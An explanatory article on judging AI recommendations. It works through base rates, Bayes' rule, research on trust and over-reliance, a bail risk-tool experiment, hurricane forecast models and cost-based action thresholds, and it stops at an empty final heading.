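# Deciding with AI recommendations: how likely they are to be right and what errors cost

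## What a model's recommendation is, and the two questions to ask of it

Many decisions now start with a suggestion from a computer model. Hospital software marks a scan as suspicious, a school district's software lists the pupils most likely to drop out, and a chatbot tells someone with a bad headache whether to rest or call an ambulance. The model's output is a recommendation, a proposed answer or action that a person can accept or reject. How people should use such recommendations depends on how likely they are to be right and how serious the mistakes would be. Psychologists study how people actually use them, and were doing so in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed.

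In a hypothetical example, a clinic screens 1,000 patients for a disease that 50 of them have. Its screening tool flags 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ill | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Healthy | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The tool is right about the 45 ill patients it flags and the 855 healthy patients it doesn't flag. That is 900 of the 1,000 patients, so it is 90% accurate.

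Now a doctor sees one patient with a flag. Of the 140 patients with a flag, only 45 are ill, so this patient's chance of being ill is about one in three, not 90%. The tool's 90% accuracy is an average over all 1,000 patients, and most of it comes from the 860 without a flag, about whom the tool is almost always right. A tool that never flagged anybody would be 95% accurate, because 950 of the patients are healthy, but it would miss all 50 who are ill.

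The doctor can't decide what to do from the one-in-three chance alone either, because the decision also depends on the follow-up and the disease. If the follow-up is a cheap blood test and the disease kills within months, one in three is far more than enough reason to order the test. The same chance looks like a reason to wait if the follow-up is major surgery and the disease grows so slowly that most patients never notice it.

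So the doctor needs answers to two questions. The first is how likely this recommendation is to be right, given its content and the circumstances behind it, which is called its conditional accuracy. The second is how bad each possible mistake would be. Data about the tool and the patients can settle the first question, but how bad a missed disease is compared with a needless operation depends on what the patient and the doctor care about.

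### The basic vocabulary

A false positive is a flag, or an action, when the condition is absent, and the tool produces 95 of them. A false negative is an all-clear, or a failure to act, when the condition is present, and the tool produces 5. The base rate, here 5%, is how common the condition is among the cases being considered, before any evidence about a particular case. If the same tool were used in a clinic where half the patients were ill, its flags would be much more likely to be correct. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the exact probability.

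A patient either has the disease or doesn't, so the probability for one patient is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone with the doctor's information should expect the disease. For example, someone whose degree of belief is 32% should be willing to pay up to 32 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the patient turns out to be ill. Two people with different information can reasonably hold different probabilities about the same patient, which matters whenever the doctor has noticed something the tool was not given.

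Expected cost is the cost of an outcome multiplied by its probability, so a 5% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected cost of $50. Costs can also be measured in units other than money. A doctor can compare the expected cost of acting with the expected cost of holding back. The action threshold is the probability at which the two are equal.

Research on AI advice often treats all errors as equally serious. In a typical set-up, which Li and Steyvers (2025) describe in *Beyond Accuracy*, a person sees a model's prediction with a confidence score, then either accepts the prediction or keeps their own answer. A correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the best policy is the one that gets the most answers right. This scoring is reasonable for their experiment, in which people judged which colour of dot was most common on a screen. It would be a poor description of clinical decisions,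 and Li and Steyvers note that their model can be extended to unequal payoffs. They also state that an AI model's overall accuracy gives no information about whether an individual prediction is reliable.

### Predictions, confidence and actions

A model's recommendation can include a prediction, a stated confidence and a recommended action. A prediction is a claim about what is or will be the case, such as "this patient has the disease". A stated confidence is the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right, given as a probability or in words, such as "80%" or "very likely". A recommended action is a proposal about what to do, such as "order a biopsy". The flag in the example is only a prediction, with no stated confidence or recommended action, although a busy clinic may well treat it as an instruction.

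Wisconsin's dropout warning system for schools produces the first two but not the third. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), educators receive a risk category for each middle-school student (low, moderate or high) and a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the student will graduate on time. Tutoring might help a student with a score of 0.6 a lot or not at all, and the score would be the same either way.

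To act on a prediction, someone has to work out what would happen under each available action. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) compares interfaces for clinicians that differ in how much of this work they do. One interface displayed the patient's overall risk regardless of treatment. Another displayed the risk under a treatment plan after the clinician picked it, and marked any statistically significant difference from the alternatives. A clinician could infer a recommended plan from the second display when one plan's risk was clearly lower, but a treatment with a lower risk of death can have other drawbacks that the score doesn't include.

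A model can also be much better at one kind of output than at another. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but picked the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, in only 56.3%. These are old models, and naming any one of several acceptable conditions is easier than picking the single best of five options. Still, good results on diagnosis would have given little warning of how often the models recommended the wrong course of action.

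### Trust and reliance

The early research on these problems concerned autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary, calling over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". They argued that disuse commonly comes from false alarms, often because designers ignore the base rate when they trade false alarms off against missed events. The low base rate also causes many false alarms in the screening tool. It wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, and there are 19 healthy patients for every ill one, so about two flags in three are false. A doctor who sees enough false flags may start ignoring all of them, including the 45 for patients who are ill.

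The other classic reference is Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which described trust as the link between what people believe about a machine and what they do with it. It opens with examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

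Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, which for a model's recommendations can be measured as how often the person follows the model when the two disagree. Beliefs about the system shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, but the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a controller fully and still not use it because switching it on takes too long. Workload and the person's confidence in their own ability also affect reliance.

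Lee and See wanted trust to match what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and leads to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and leads to disuse. Trust should also rise and fall appreciably when capability does, and it should be specific to the function in use and the situation at the moment. A doctor with well-matched trust in the screening tool would rely heavily on an all-clear and only lightly on a flag, and would revise both views if the clinic began to see a different group of patients.

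People's answers to questionnaires about trust don't predict very well how much they will rely on a system. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected only 18.7%, although one would expect complacent people to detect fewer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher trust scores followed an AI system's advice more often, but the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation.

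Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss two-option reasoning questions with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each one. On the fifth question, 61% of this group still ended up with the chatbot's answer, compared with the roughly 40% that the researchers estimated would switch by chance. Yet when asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, the group gave an average of 2.5 out of 7. Each student had been especially unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible, so 61% is not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use. The result is still strange, because when there are only two options,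 you can get the right answer from an adviser who is always wrong by picking the other one.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and concludes that measures of trust don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A person may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway. Over-reliance means following a model more often than a rational person with the same information would, and under-reliance means following it less often, so following a model often isn't in itself a mistake.

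### Models that answer questions of any kind

The screening tool does one job, so someone can run it on a few thousand past patients, count the errors and estimate how often its flags will be right in a similar clinic. Language models are much harder to test this way because they can be asked almost any question.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, point out that a general-purpose model has no fixed set of tasks on which to test it. Its accuracy in use depends on which questions people bring to it, and they choose those questions partly by generalising from the answers they have already seen. One of their examples involves two models. The weaker one can do arithmetic and nothing else. The stronger one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the weaker model's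 limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. A user who sees the stronger model handle the harder calculus gives it all three kinds of question, and if these come up equally often, a third of the answers are wrong. (The stronger model has also done more useful work, so whether this user is worse off depends on what the wrong answers cost.)

Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise from a model's answers by collecting 18,972 judgements. In each, a person saw a model's response to one question and said whether it changed how well they expected the model to do on another. The researchers used these data to predict which questions people would give to various models. When mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models of the time could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would give them, because a few good answers made people too confident. Today's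 models make fewer errors, but users still have to guess where those errors are.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, puts this guess and the cost of a mistake into one formula. The value of using a model on task *x*, compared with doing without it, is

U(*x*) = 1 − σ²(*x*)/*q*

where σ²(*x*) is the model's expected squared error on that task and *q* is a measure of the stakes, which gets smaller as errors become more costly relative to the benefit of a correct answer. Using the model pays only when σ²(*x*) is below *q*. The trouble is that the user typically sees some overall measure of quality and not σ²(*x*).

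Overall measures can also make a model look more reliable than it is, which Gans explains using a bridge. Its spans alternate between 2 metres, which are safe, and 8 metres, which sag. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average length of the span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports halves every span but leaves the 80% unchanged, and Gans uses this to explain why better models can still fail in surprising ways. The argument assumes that tasks fall evenly along the bridge. People who have learned where the long spans are can avoid them, and in Gans's model this makes even a very uneven tool worth having.

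In a conversation, the user writes the input, so the reliability of the advice depends partly on the user. In the study by Bean and colleagues, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Members of the public using the models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, compared with 94.9% for the same models working alone.

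A long answer is also harder to judge than a flag, because it can be mostly right but wrong on the point that matters. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, worry that people take fluent, confident prose as a sign of accuracy, and that a model's competence on many subjects makes it seem competent on all of them. Answers often don't show the evidence behind them either. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Among answers containing a claim or recommendation that a user could check, 31.9% referred to research, experts or some other authority, and 1.33% included a written-out web address. Users asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. Some of the others may have checked elsewhere, but the transcripts wouldn't show it.

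The clinic eventually learns which patients were ill, so it can count how often the recommendations were right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a career move or a quarrel with a friend may never learn whether the advice was good. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues varied whether people saw the correct answers along the way. Those who saw the answers then followed the chatbot's advice 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. For those who didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

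## How often a recommendation of a given kind is right

The simplest way to estimate how likely a flag is to be right is to count how many earlier flags were right. For the screening tool, 45 of 140 flags were right (32%), as were 855 of 860 all-clears (99.4%). The tool therefore has a separate conditional accuracy for each kind of recommendation it gives the doctor.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule does the same count with proportions instead of patients. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of ill patients that the tool flags and *f* the share of healthy patients that it flags. Of all the patients, a fraction *s* × *b* are ill and have a flag, and a fraction *f* × (1 − *b*) are healthy and have a flag. Dividing the ill patients with a flag by everyone with a flag gives

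P(ill | flag) = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

where P(ill | flag) means the probability of illness given a flag. With the clinic's numbers this is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), which is 32% again.

Now suppose the clinic starts screening the general public, and only 1% of the people who come are ill. Among 1,000 of them, 10 are ill and the tool flags 9. The other 990 are healthy and the tool flags 99. So 9 of the 108 flags are right, or 8%. The tool has not changed, and its overall accuracy is still 90%, because it classifies 9 ill people and 891 healthy ones correctly.

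| Base rate | Flags that are right | All-clears that are right | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | 32% | 99.4% | 90% |
| 1% | 8% | 99.9% | 90% |

A more sensitive tool would hardly help. If it caught all 10 ill people instead of 9, only 9% of its flags would be right. For half the flags to be right with 9 ill people caught, the manufacturer would have to cut the false flags from 99 to 9, which means wrongly flagging about 0.9% of healthy people instead of 10%. When a condition is rare, the share of healthy people a tool flags affects how often its flags are right far more than the share of ill people it catches.

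The table assumes that *s* and *f* stay the same when the base rate changes, but they may not. Patients referred by a specialist often have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, so a tool that caught 90% of cases among them might catch a smaller share among the general public. Bayes' rule with the old rates gives a good first estimate for a new clinic, but counting how often the tool's recommendations are right in that clinic gives a better one.

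### Alarms for rare events

Alarms have the same problem. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) observes that only a small proportion of a detector's warnings may be true, even when the detector is very sensitive and has a very strict threshold. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) argues that car collisions are so rare that most collision warnings will be false, even if the system has a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate.

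Suppose a car's warning system assesses 100,000 situations, one of which is about to end in a crash. The system is certain to detect the coming crash, and it gives a false alarm in one in 1,000 of the other situations. The driver gets about 100 false alarms and one true one, and on average hears 50 of the false alarms before the true one.

People do not fully learn to ignore warnings as poor as this. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students performed a visual detection task, like that of a factory operator, with the help of a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but they kept responding to uninformative ones until the end of the experiment. Uninformative warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information the students were judging.

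Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system may have two dimensions. Compliance is acting when a warning comes, and reliance, in this narrower sense, is carrying on as normal when there is no warning.

### Which past cases to count

Now suppose the patient is atypical, a 35-year-old at a clinic where most of the 1,000 patients are over 60. To estimate how often flags are right, the doctor could count all 140 flags or only those for patients under 40. Philosophers and statisticians call this choice the reference class problem.

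The younger patients are a better match, but there are fewer of them. Say the tool has flagged 12 people under 40, and 6 of them were ill. That suggests a rate of 50%, but with only 12 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 79% (the 95% confidence interval). The 140 flags give a much narrower range, about 25% to 40%, but those patients may be the wrong comparison group.

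The doctor can compromise by counting the large group as a limited number of extra cases. If it counts as 20 cases with a 32% rate, it contributes 6.4 ill patients, and the estimate for the 35-year-old is (6 + 6.4) / (12 + 20), or 39%. The number 20 is a judgement about how much age is likely to matter. A doctor who thinks the disease is quite different in young people would use a smaller number. The choice matters less as cases accumulate. With 120 flags for younger patients, 60 of them right, the same method gives 47%.

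It makes sense to split cases only by factors that could change how often the tool is right, such as age or the type of scanner, because someone who tries enough splits will eventually find a group with an unusual record by chance. The tool's stated confidence can also be used to split cases, if the tool is right more often when its confidence is higher.

People who use chatbots usually have far less to go on than the clinic does. Imagine someone who has asked a chatbot 20 questions about tax, checked every answer and found them all right. If the chatbot's true error rate is *e*, the chance of 20 right answers in a row is (1 − *e*)²⁰. That chance is 36% for an error rate of 5%, and 12% for an error rate of 10%. It only drops to 5% when the error rate reaches

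*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

An AI that answers all 20 of 20 questions correctly could still have an error rate as high as about 14%, or one answer in seven, by the usual 95% standard. When every answer is right, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers, which here gives 15%. It takes 59 right answers in a row to rule out an error rate above 5%, and 299 to rule out one above 1%.

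The 14% is an upper limit, not a best guess. Someone who initially thought every error rate equally likely would now put the chance that the next answer is wrong at 1 in 22, or 4.5%. Both figures assume that the next question resembles the first 20. If those were all about ordinary payslips, they are weak evidence of how accurate the answers on inheritance tax will be. Many users also never check the answers, so their "20 right answers" are only 20 answers after which nothing obviously went wrong.

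### When a track record stops applying

A long record can also mislead if something has changed since, and the people may be different, for example. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) used artificial patients to test two versions of a tool that distinguishes the common cold, influenza and dengue fever by their symptoms. The first version was 95.0% accurate on its training cases, but about 90% of those were dengue, so a tool that always answered "dengue" would have scored about 90%. On test patients with roughly equal numbers of each disease, its accuracy fell to 73.2%. The second version, trained on equal numbers of each disease, was 82.8% accurate on its training cases and 81.9% accurate on the test patients. Anyone who chose the version with the higher training accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the test patients.

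The inputs may also go wrong. A hospital might switch to a new laboratory system that sends the screening tool last year's blood results, or sends none, which the tool treats as a normal result. Each recommendation would look the same as before, but the clinic could notice a change in the number of patients flagged long before it learned which patients were ill. The tool flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so it should flag at least 10% of any large group, even if everyone in it is healthy. If it flags only 60 of the next 1,000 patients, a lower base rate can't explain the drop, and the clinic should check the inputs or ask whether the manufacturer has changed the model.

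Reliability also varies by task and by how far ahead a model is forecasting. Hurricane forecasts are never exactly right about a storm's position, so forecasters measure reliability by average error. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported results for the 2026 season through September 6 in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Google DeepMind's AI model beat the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days, but it did only about as well as the official forecasts on storm strength. The most accurate strength forecasts came from HCCA, an aid that draws on the best-performing models and corrects their biases.

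An emergency planner should therefore favour DeepMind's model when deciding which stretch of coast to prepare, but has no such reason to prefer it to the official forecast when deciding how strong a storm to prepare for. The 30% figure also shouldn't be applied to a forecast for tomorrow, since the model's advantage was most striking at four and five days. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

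The gap between tasks was wider still for the AI model from the European forecasting centre. Lowry wrote that it showed great promise on storm tracks in 2025, but that its forecasts of strength were worse than a simple estimate from past climate. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the errors in strength to a third when they tested it on storms from 2025. The poor record therefore doesn't describe the corrected model, which in September had been in use for only a few weeks. The correction applied only to single forecasts and not yet to ensembles, which are sets of many forecasts run together and which professional forecasters find more useful. A forecaster who knew only that the model had been fixed could easily have trusted the uncorrected ensembles.

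Average error also doesn't measure how much a forecast changes from one update to the next. For Hurricane Lowell, DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than its competitors, but its early forecasts shifted erratically. The National Hurricane Center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because people make expensive decisions, such as evacuations, based on each one.

The season also raised a reference class problem. According to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026), the first Atlantic hurricane didn't form until October 7, so all the hurricanes in the record through September 6 were in the Pacific, and the Atlantic storms were all weaker. When Hurricane Isaias headed for Florida in October, forecasters could judge how well the models would do only from Pacific hurricanes or earlier seasons.

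DeepMind's good record carried over to Isaias. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reported that three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the right place. The older physics-based ensembles, which have much longer records, put the landfall too far west and at least a day late. Their track errors were more than double the five-year average. One storm is a tiny sample, but it shows how much a single case can differ from a long-run average.

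### Outcomes that nobody sees

People can observe a hurricane's path whatever the forecast was, but in many other fields the decision determines whether anyone finds out if the recommendation was right. Suppose the clinic gives a follow-up test only to patients with a flag. It will find the 45 who are ill and the 95 who aren't, but the 5 ill patients with an all-clear will go home untested, so the clinic's records will contain no missed cases. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which people see the outcomes of only some decisions, and which ones they see depends on what the decision-makers chose.

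In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to impose cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, improves these decisions. The tool uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond.

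For the main results, the researchers counted cash bail as correct if the person would have committed a new crime after release on a signature bond. Nobody can observe this when the judge imposes cash bail. Studying only the people who got a signature bond doesn't solve the problem, because the judge picks them partly for reasons that don't appear in any data. High-risk people who get a signature bond may well be safer than high-risk people who get cash bail.

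The researchers got around this with an experiment. In each of 1,891 first-arrest cases, chance determined whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation, but the researchers had the recommendation for every case. The arrested people did not know whether the judge had seen it, so showing it to the judge could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision.

Because the two groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The researchers can see that good outcome only when the judge releases the person, not when the judge imposes needless cash bail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 1,000 cases, and that 560 people get a signature bond and stay out of trouble with the recommendation, compared with 530 without it. If both groups have the same number of people who would stay out of trouble,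 the recommendation prevented 30 needless cash bails. Nobody knows whether the number fell from 100 to 70 or from 200 to 170, but the difference is enough to tell whether the recommendation helped. The opposite error, a new crime after a signature bond, is visible in both groups, so the researchers could compare it directly.

Judging the tool on its own is harder, because it never made any decisions. The researchers can see who was right when the tool recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, but not when it was the other way around. For those cases, they worked out the best and worst results the tool could have had, which gives a range for the difference between the tool and the judge. When the two disagreed, the tool's recommendation tended to be harsher, so relatively few outcomes were unknown and the range was narrow enough to be useful.

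The judge agreed with the tool about 5.6 percentage points more often when shown its recommendation. The judge's overall error rate did not change significantly, nor did the rates of needless cash bail or new crimes after release. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these estimates as relatively precise, so a large benefit is unlikely. The recommendation evidently changed some decisions, but some of those changes must have been for the worse, or errors would have fallen.

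The tool alone would have imposed needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge, with no clear difference in the number of new crimes it failed to predict. The judge alone was clearly better overall if a needless cash bail counted at least 1.78 times as heavily as a new crime after release. Below that ratio, it was unclear which was better at any weighting the researchers tried. The researchers also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, now an old language model, and its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions too.

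The researchers then looked for the kinds of case in which a judge should follow the tool. Narrow groups were again a problem because some combinations of risk scores occurred only once or twice, so they considered only rules that changed in one direction as the scores rose. The resulting rule was to follow the tool only when it gave a warning of violence and the other two scores were fairly high. A similar rule for when to show the judge the recommendation would have cut the error rate by only about one percentage point.

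These results come from interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the full experiment, and the researchers present them mainly as an illustration of their method. Their definition of a correct decision is also limited, because it depends only on what a person would do on a signature bond and not on whether cash bail would have prevented it. Cash bail therefore counts as correct even if the person would have committed the same crime after paying it.

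### Ignoring the base rate

People can misjudge how often a recommendation is right even when they have all the necessary numbers. The best-known mistake is base rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common a condition is. Von Felten and colleagues give a standard example in which a mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those with a positive result have it. Many people, including physicians, answer 80%.

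Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues argue in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that over-reliance on AI is often this same mistake. They treat an AI system's suggestion as evidence that a person should combine, using Bayes' rule, with how likely the conclusion was beforehand. A person who ignores that prior likelihood and goes by the system's reliability alone will over-rely on the system.

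People can make the mistake in two ways. They can assume that the possibilities are equally likely at the start, which for a disease means a base rate of 50%, or they can confuse the chance of a flag given illness with the chance of illness given a flag. For the screening tool, both errors lead the doctor to believe that a flagged patient has a 90% chance of being ill, when the true chance is 32%. For the mammogram, the first error gives 89% and the second gives 80%, so a researcher who asked people for a number could tell which error they were making.

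This account has the advantage of working for decisions whose outcome nobody will know for years. Mikhaylova and colleagues use an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which a recruiter judges whether a candidate for a management job will stay for three years. A recruiter who is impressed by the CV and never asks how many managers in that field last three years has reasoned badly, whether or not the candidate stays. By contrast, researchers who count how often people accept wrong advice need to know the right answer.

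*Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that making an AI system more accurate, with no other change, may worsen over-reliance. Suppose a new version of the screening tool catches 99% of ill patients instead of 90% and still flags 10% of healthy ones. A flag is now right 34% of the time instead of 32%. But a doctor who mistakes the detection rate for the chance of illness will go from 90% to 99% sure that a flagged patient is ill, and so become more overconfident.

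But base rate neglect can't fully explain over-reliance, because it should also make people trust some recommendations too little. A doctor who ignores the base rate will think an all-clear from the screening tool is 90% reliable, when it is 99.4% reliable, and may order unnecessary follow-up tests. Someone who accepts a recommendation because they are tired or rushed also ignores the base rate, but a lesson in probability wouldn't help them. The first of these two papers offers an argument and an interface design, but no experiment. The second reanalyses data from a study of forensic decisions and finds that the biased reasoning may vary from case to case instead of being a stable habit of particular people. This is some support for the idea that base rate neglect causes over-reliance, but it doesn't show how much over-reliance has this cause.

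Von Felten and colleagues ran an experiment with their two disease tools. They recruited 46 people in the United Kingdom, most with little medical knowledge, and told them that in Europe colds are extremely common, influenza is common and dengue is very rare. Each person diagnosed 120 fictitious patients from lists of symptoms, 60 with each tool. Participants gave a first answer, saw the tool's advice and could then change their answer. The researchers chose cases on which each tool was right exactly half the time, so any difference in behaviour between the tools came from the kind of errors they made, not the number.

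In the study, when a person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, people switched to the advice 55% of the time with the balanced tool, but only 12% of the time with the tool that had learned mostly from dengue cases. When the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced tool and 75% of the time with the dengue-heavy tool. They had apparently noticed that something was wrong with a tool that kept diagnosing dengue, and they then ignored much of its good advice as well as its bad advice.

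The advice still influenced people's diagnoses. The odds that they would diagnose dengue instead of a cold fell by about a fifth with advice from the balanced tool and rose by more than half with advice from the dengue-heavy tool. During the trials with the dengue-heavy tool, people also became more likely to choose dengue in their first answers, before they saw any advice. The researchers conclude that the tool's bias and the human tendency to neglect base rates reinforced each other.

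The problem with this conclusion is that the fictitious patients did not follow the base rates people had been told. In the balanced set the three diseases were about equally common, and the other set contained extra dengue. Someone who took the instructions seriously would almost never have diagnosed dengue and would have rejected nearly all advice to do so, and many of those rejections would have counted as mistakes. So the 12% may partly reflect good use of the base rates. However, even before the balanced tool gave any advice, people diagnosed dengue about 6 times for every 10 diagnoses of a cold. The researchers take this as a sign of little base-rate neglect, because dengue was the rarer answer, but that rate seems very high for a disease with six locally acquired cases reported in Europe.

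Forty-six people are enough to detect a drop as large as the one from 55% to 12%, which the researchers had predicted in a preregistered plan. The evidence that the two biases reinforce each other is much weaker. The researchers chose that analysis after registering the plan, and their statistical model doesn't account for each person giving 240 answers, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. They also acknowledge that people may simply have anchored on the advice. The experiment is a reason to look for the same effect among doctors with real patients, but its size could be very different there, especially with tools that are right more than half the time.

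## How the costs of the two errors decide when to act

A patient flagged by the screening tool has a 32% chance of being ill. To decide whether to treat, the doctor can compare that chance with the action threshold, which depends on how bad it would be to treat a healthy patient and how bad it would be to leave an ill one untreated.

### The action threshold

Suppose the doctor must either treat the patient or hold back. Treating a healthy patient costs cFP (the cost of a false positive), failing to treat an ill one costs cFN (the cost of a false negative), and a correct decision costs nothing. If the patient's probability of being ill is *p*, treating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × cFP, because it is a mistake only if the patient is healthy. Holding back has an expected cost of *p* × cFN. The two are equal when *p* is

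p* = cFP / (cFP + cFN)

Above this threshold, treating has the lower expected cost, and below it, not treating does. Doubling both costs doesn't change the threshold, so the doctor only needs to know their ratio. If a miss costs 10 times as much as a needless treatment, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this kind of threshold into medicine in 1975. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of a further test, which is worth doing only when the probability lies between a lower and an upper threshold. In machine learning, the usual reference is *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which derives the formula for software that sorts cases into two classes.

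With a threshold of 9%, the doctor should treat every flagged patient, even though two flags in three are false. Patients with an all-clear have a 0.6% chance of being ill and can go home. If a needless treatment costs 1 and a miss costs 10, the 95 needless treatments and 5 misses cost 95 + 50 = 145. Treating nobody would cost 500, because it would miss all 50 ill patients.

| Costs for 1,000 patients | Follow the tool | Treat nobody | Treat everybody |
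| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% are ill, a miss costs 10 | 145 | 500 | 950 |
| 5% are ill, a miss costs 1 | 100 | 50 | 950 |
| 1% are ill, a miss costs 10 | 109 | 100 | 990 |

In the second row the two errors cost the same, so the threshold is 50%. A 32% chance of illness is below that, so the clinic does better by ignoring its 90% accurate tool. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy, which amounts to using a 50% threshold whatever the errors cost.

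In the third row, the tool and the two costs are the same as in the first row, but the clinic screens the general public. Only 8% of flags are right, which is just under the 9% threshold, so following the tool costs slightly more than treating nobody.

The doctor rarely has to know exactly how much worse a miss is than a needless treatment. When 5% of patients are ill, following the tool is the best of the three policies as long as a miss is between 2.1 and 171 times as bad as a needless treatment. A doctor who can't say whether a miss is 5 or 50 times as bad can therefore follow the tool. Among the general public, the lower limit is 11, which falls between 5 and 50, so the same doctor would need a more precise estimate.

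### Working out the two costs

The cost of a miss is how much worse off an ill patient is without treatment than with it, so it excludes harm that treatment wouldn't have prevented. Say the untreated disease does 20 units of harm, and treatment reduces this to 9 but does 1 unit of harm itself. An ill patient loses 20 without treatment and 10 with it, so a miss costs 10. A doctor could easily overstate this cost by counting the full 20, which would give a threshold of 4.8%. The doctor would then treat flagged members of the public, who on average are better off without treatment.

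Elkan found another accounting problem in a cost table published with a well-known German loan dataset. In the table, lending to a customer who defaults costs a bank 5, refusing one who would have repaid costs 1, and refusing one who would have defaulted costs 0. Elkan argues that the two kinds of refusal must have the same cost, because the bank has the same amount of money after either one.

The mistake matters when someone adds up the totals. Suppose a bank lends to one customer who repays and one who defaults, and refuses one of each. It loses 4. If it instead lends to four customers who all repay, it gains 4. The difference is 8, but the table puts it at 6. The table still gives the right threshold for any one customer, which is a 1 in 6 chance of default, above which the bank should refuse the loan. Costs of this kind are safe for comparing policies on the same people, such as the three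 policies in each row of the clinic's table, but not for comparing the first row with the third, where the patients are different.

The costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card payments, a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and one that approves a legitimate payment earns 2% of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, a $100 payment if it is above 15%, and a $5,000 payment if it is above 2.3%. So the bank should refuse a $5,000 payment even if it has a 95% chance of being legitimate. A fraud tool with a single cut-off for all payments would get many of them wrong.

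### Net benefit and decision curves

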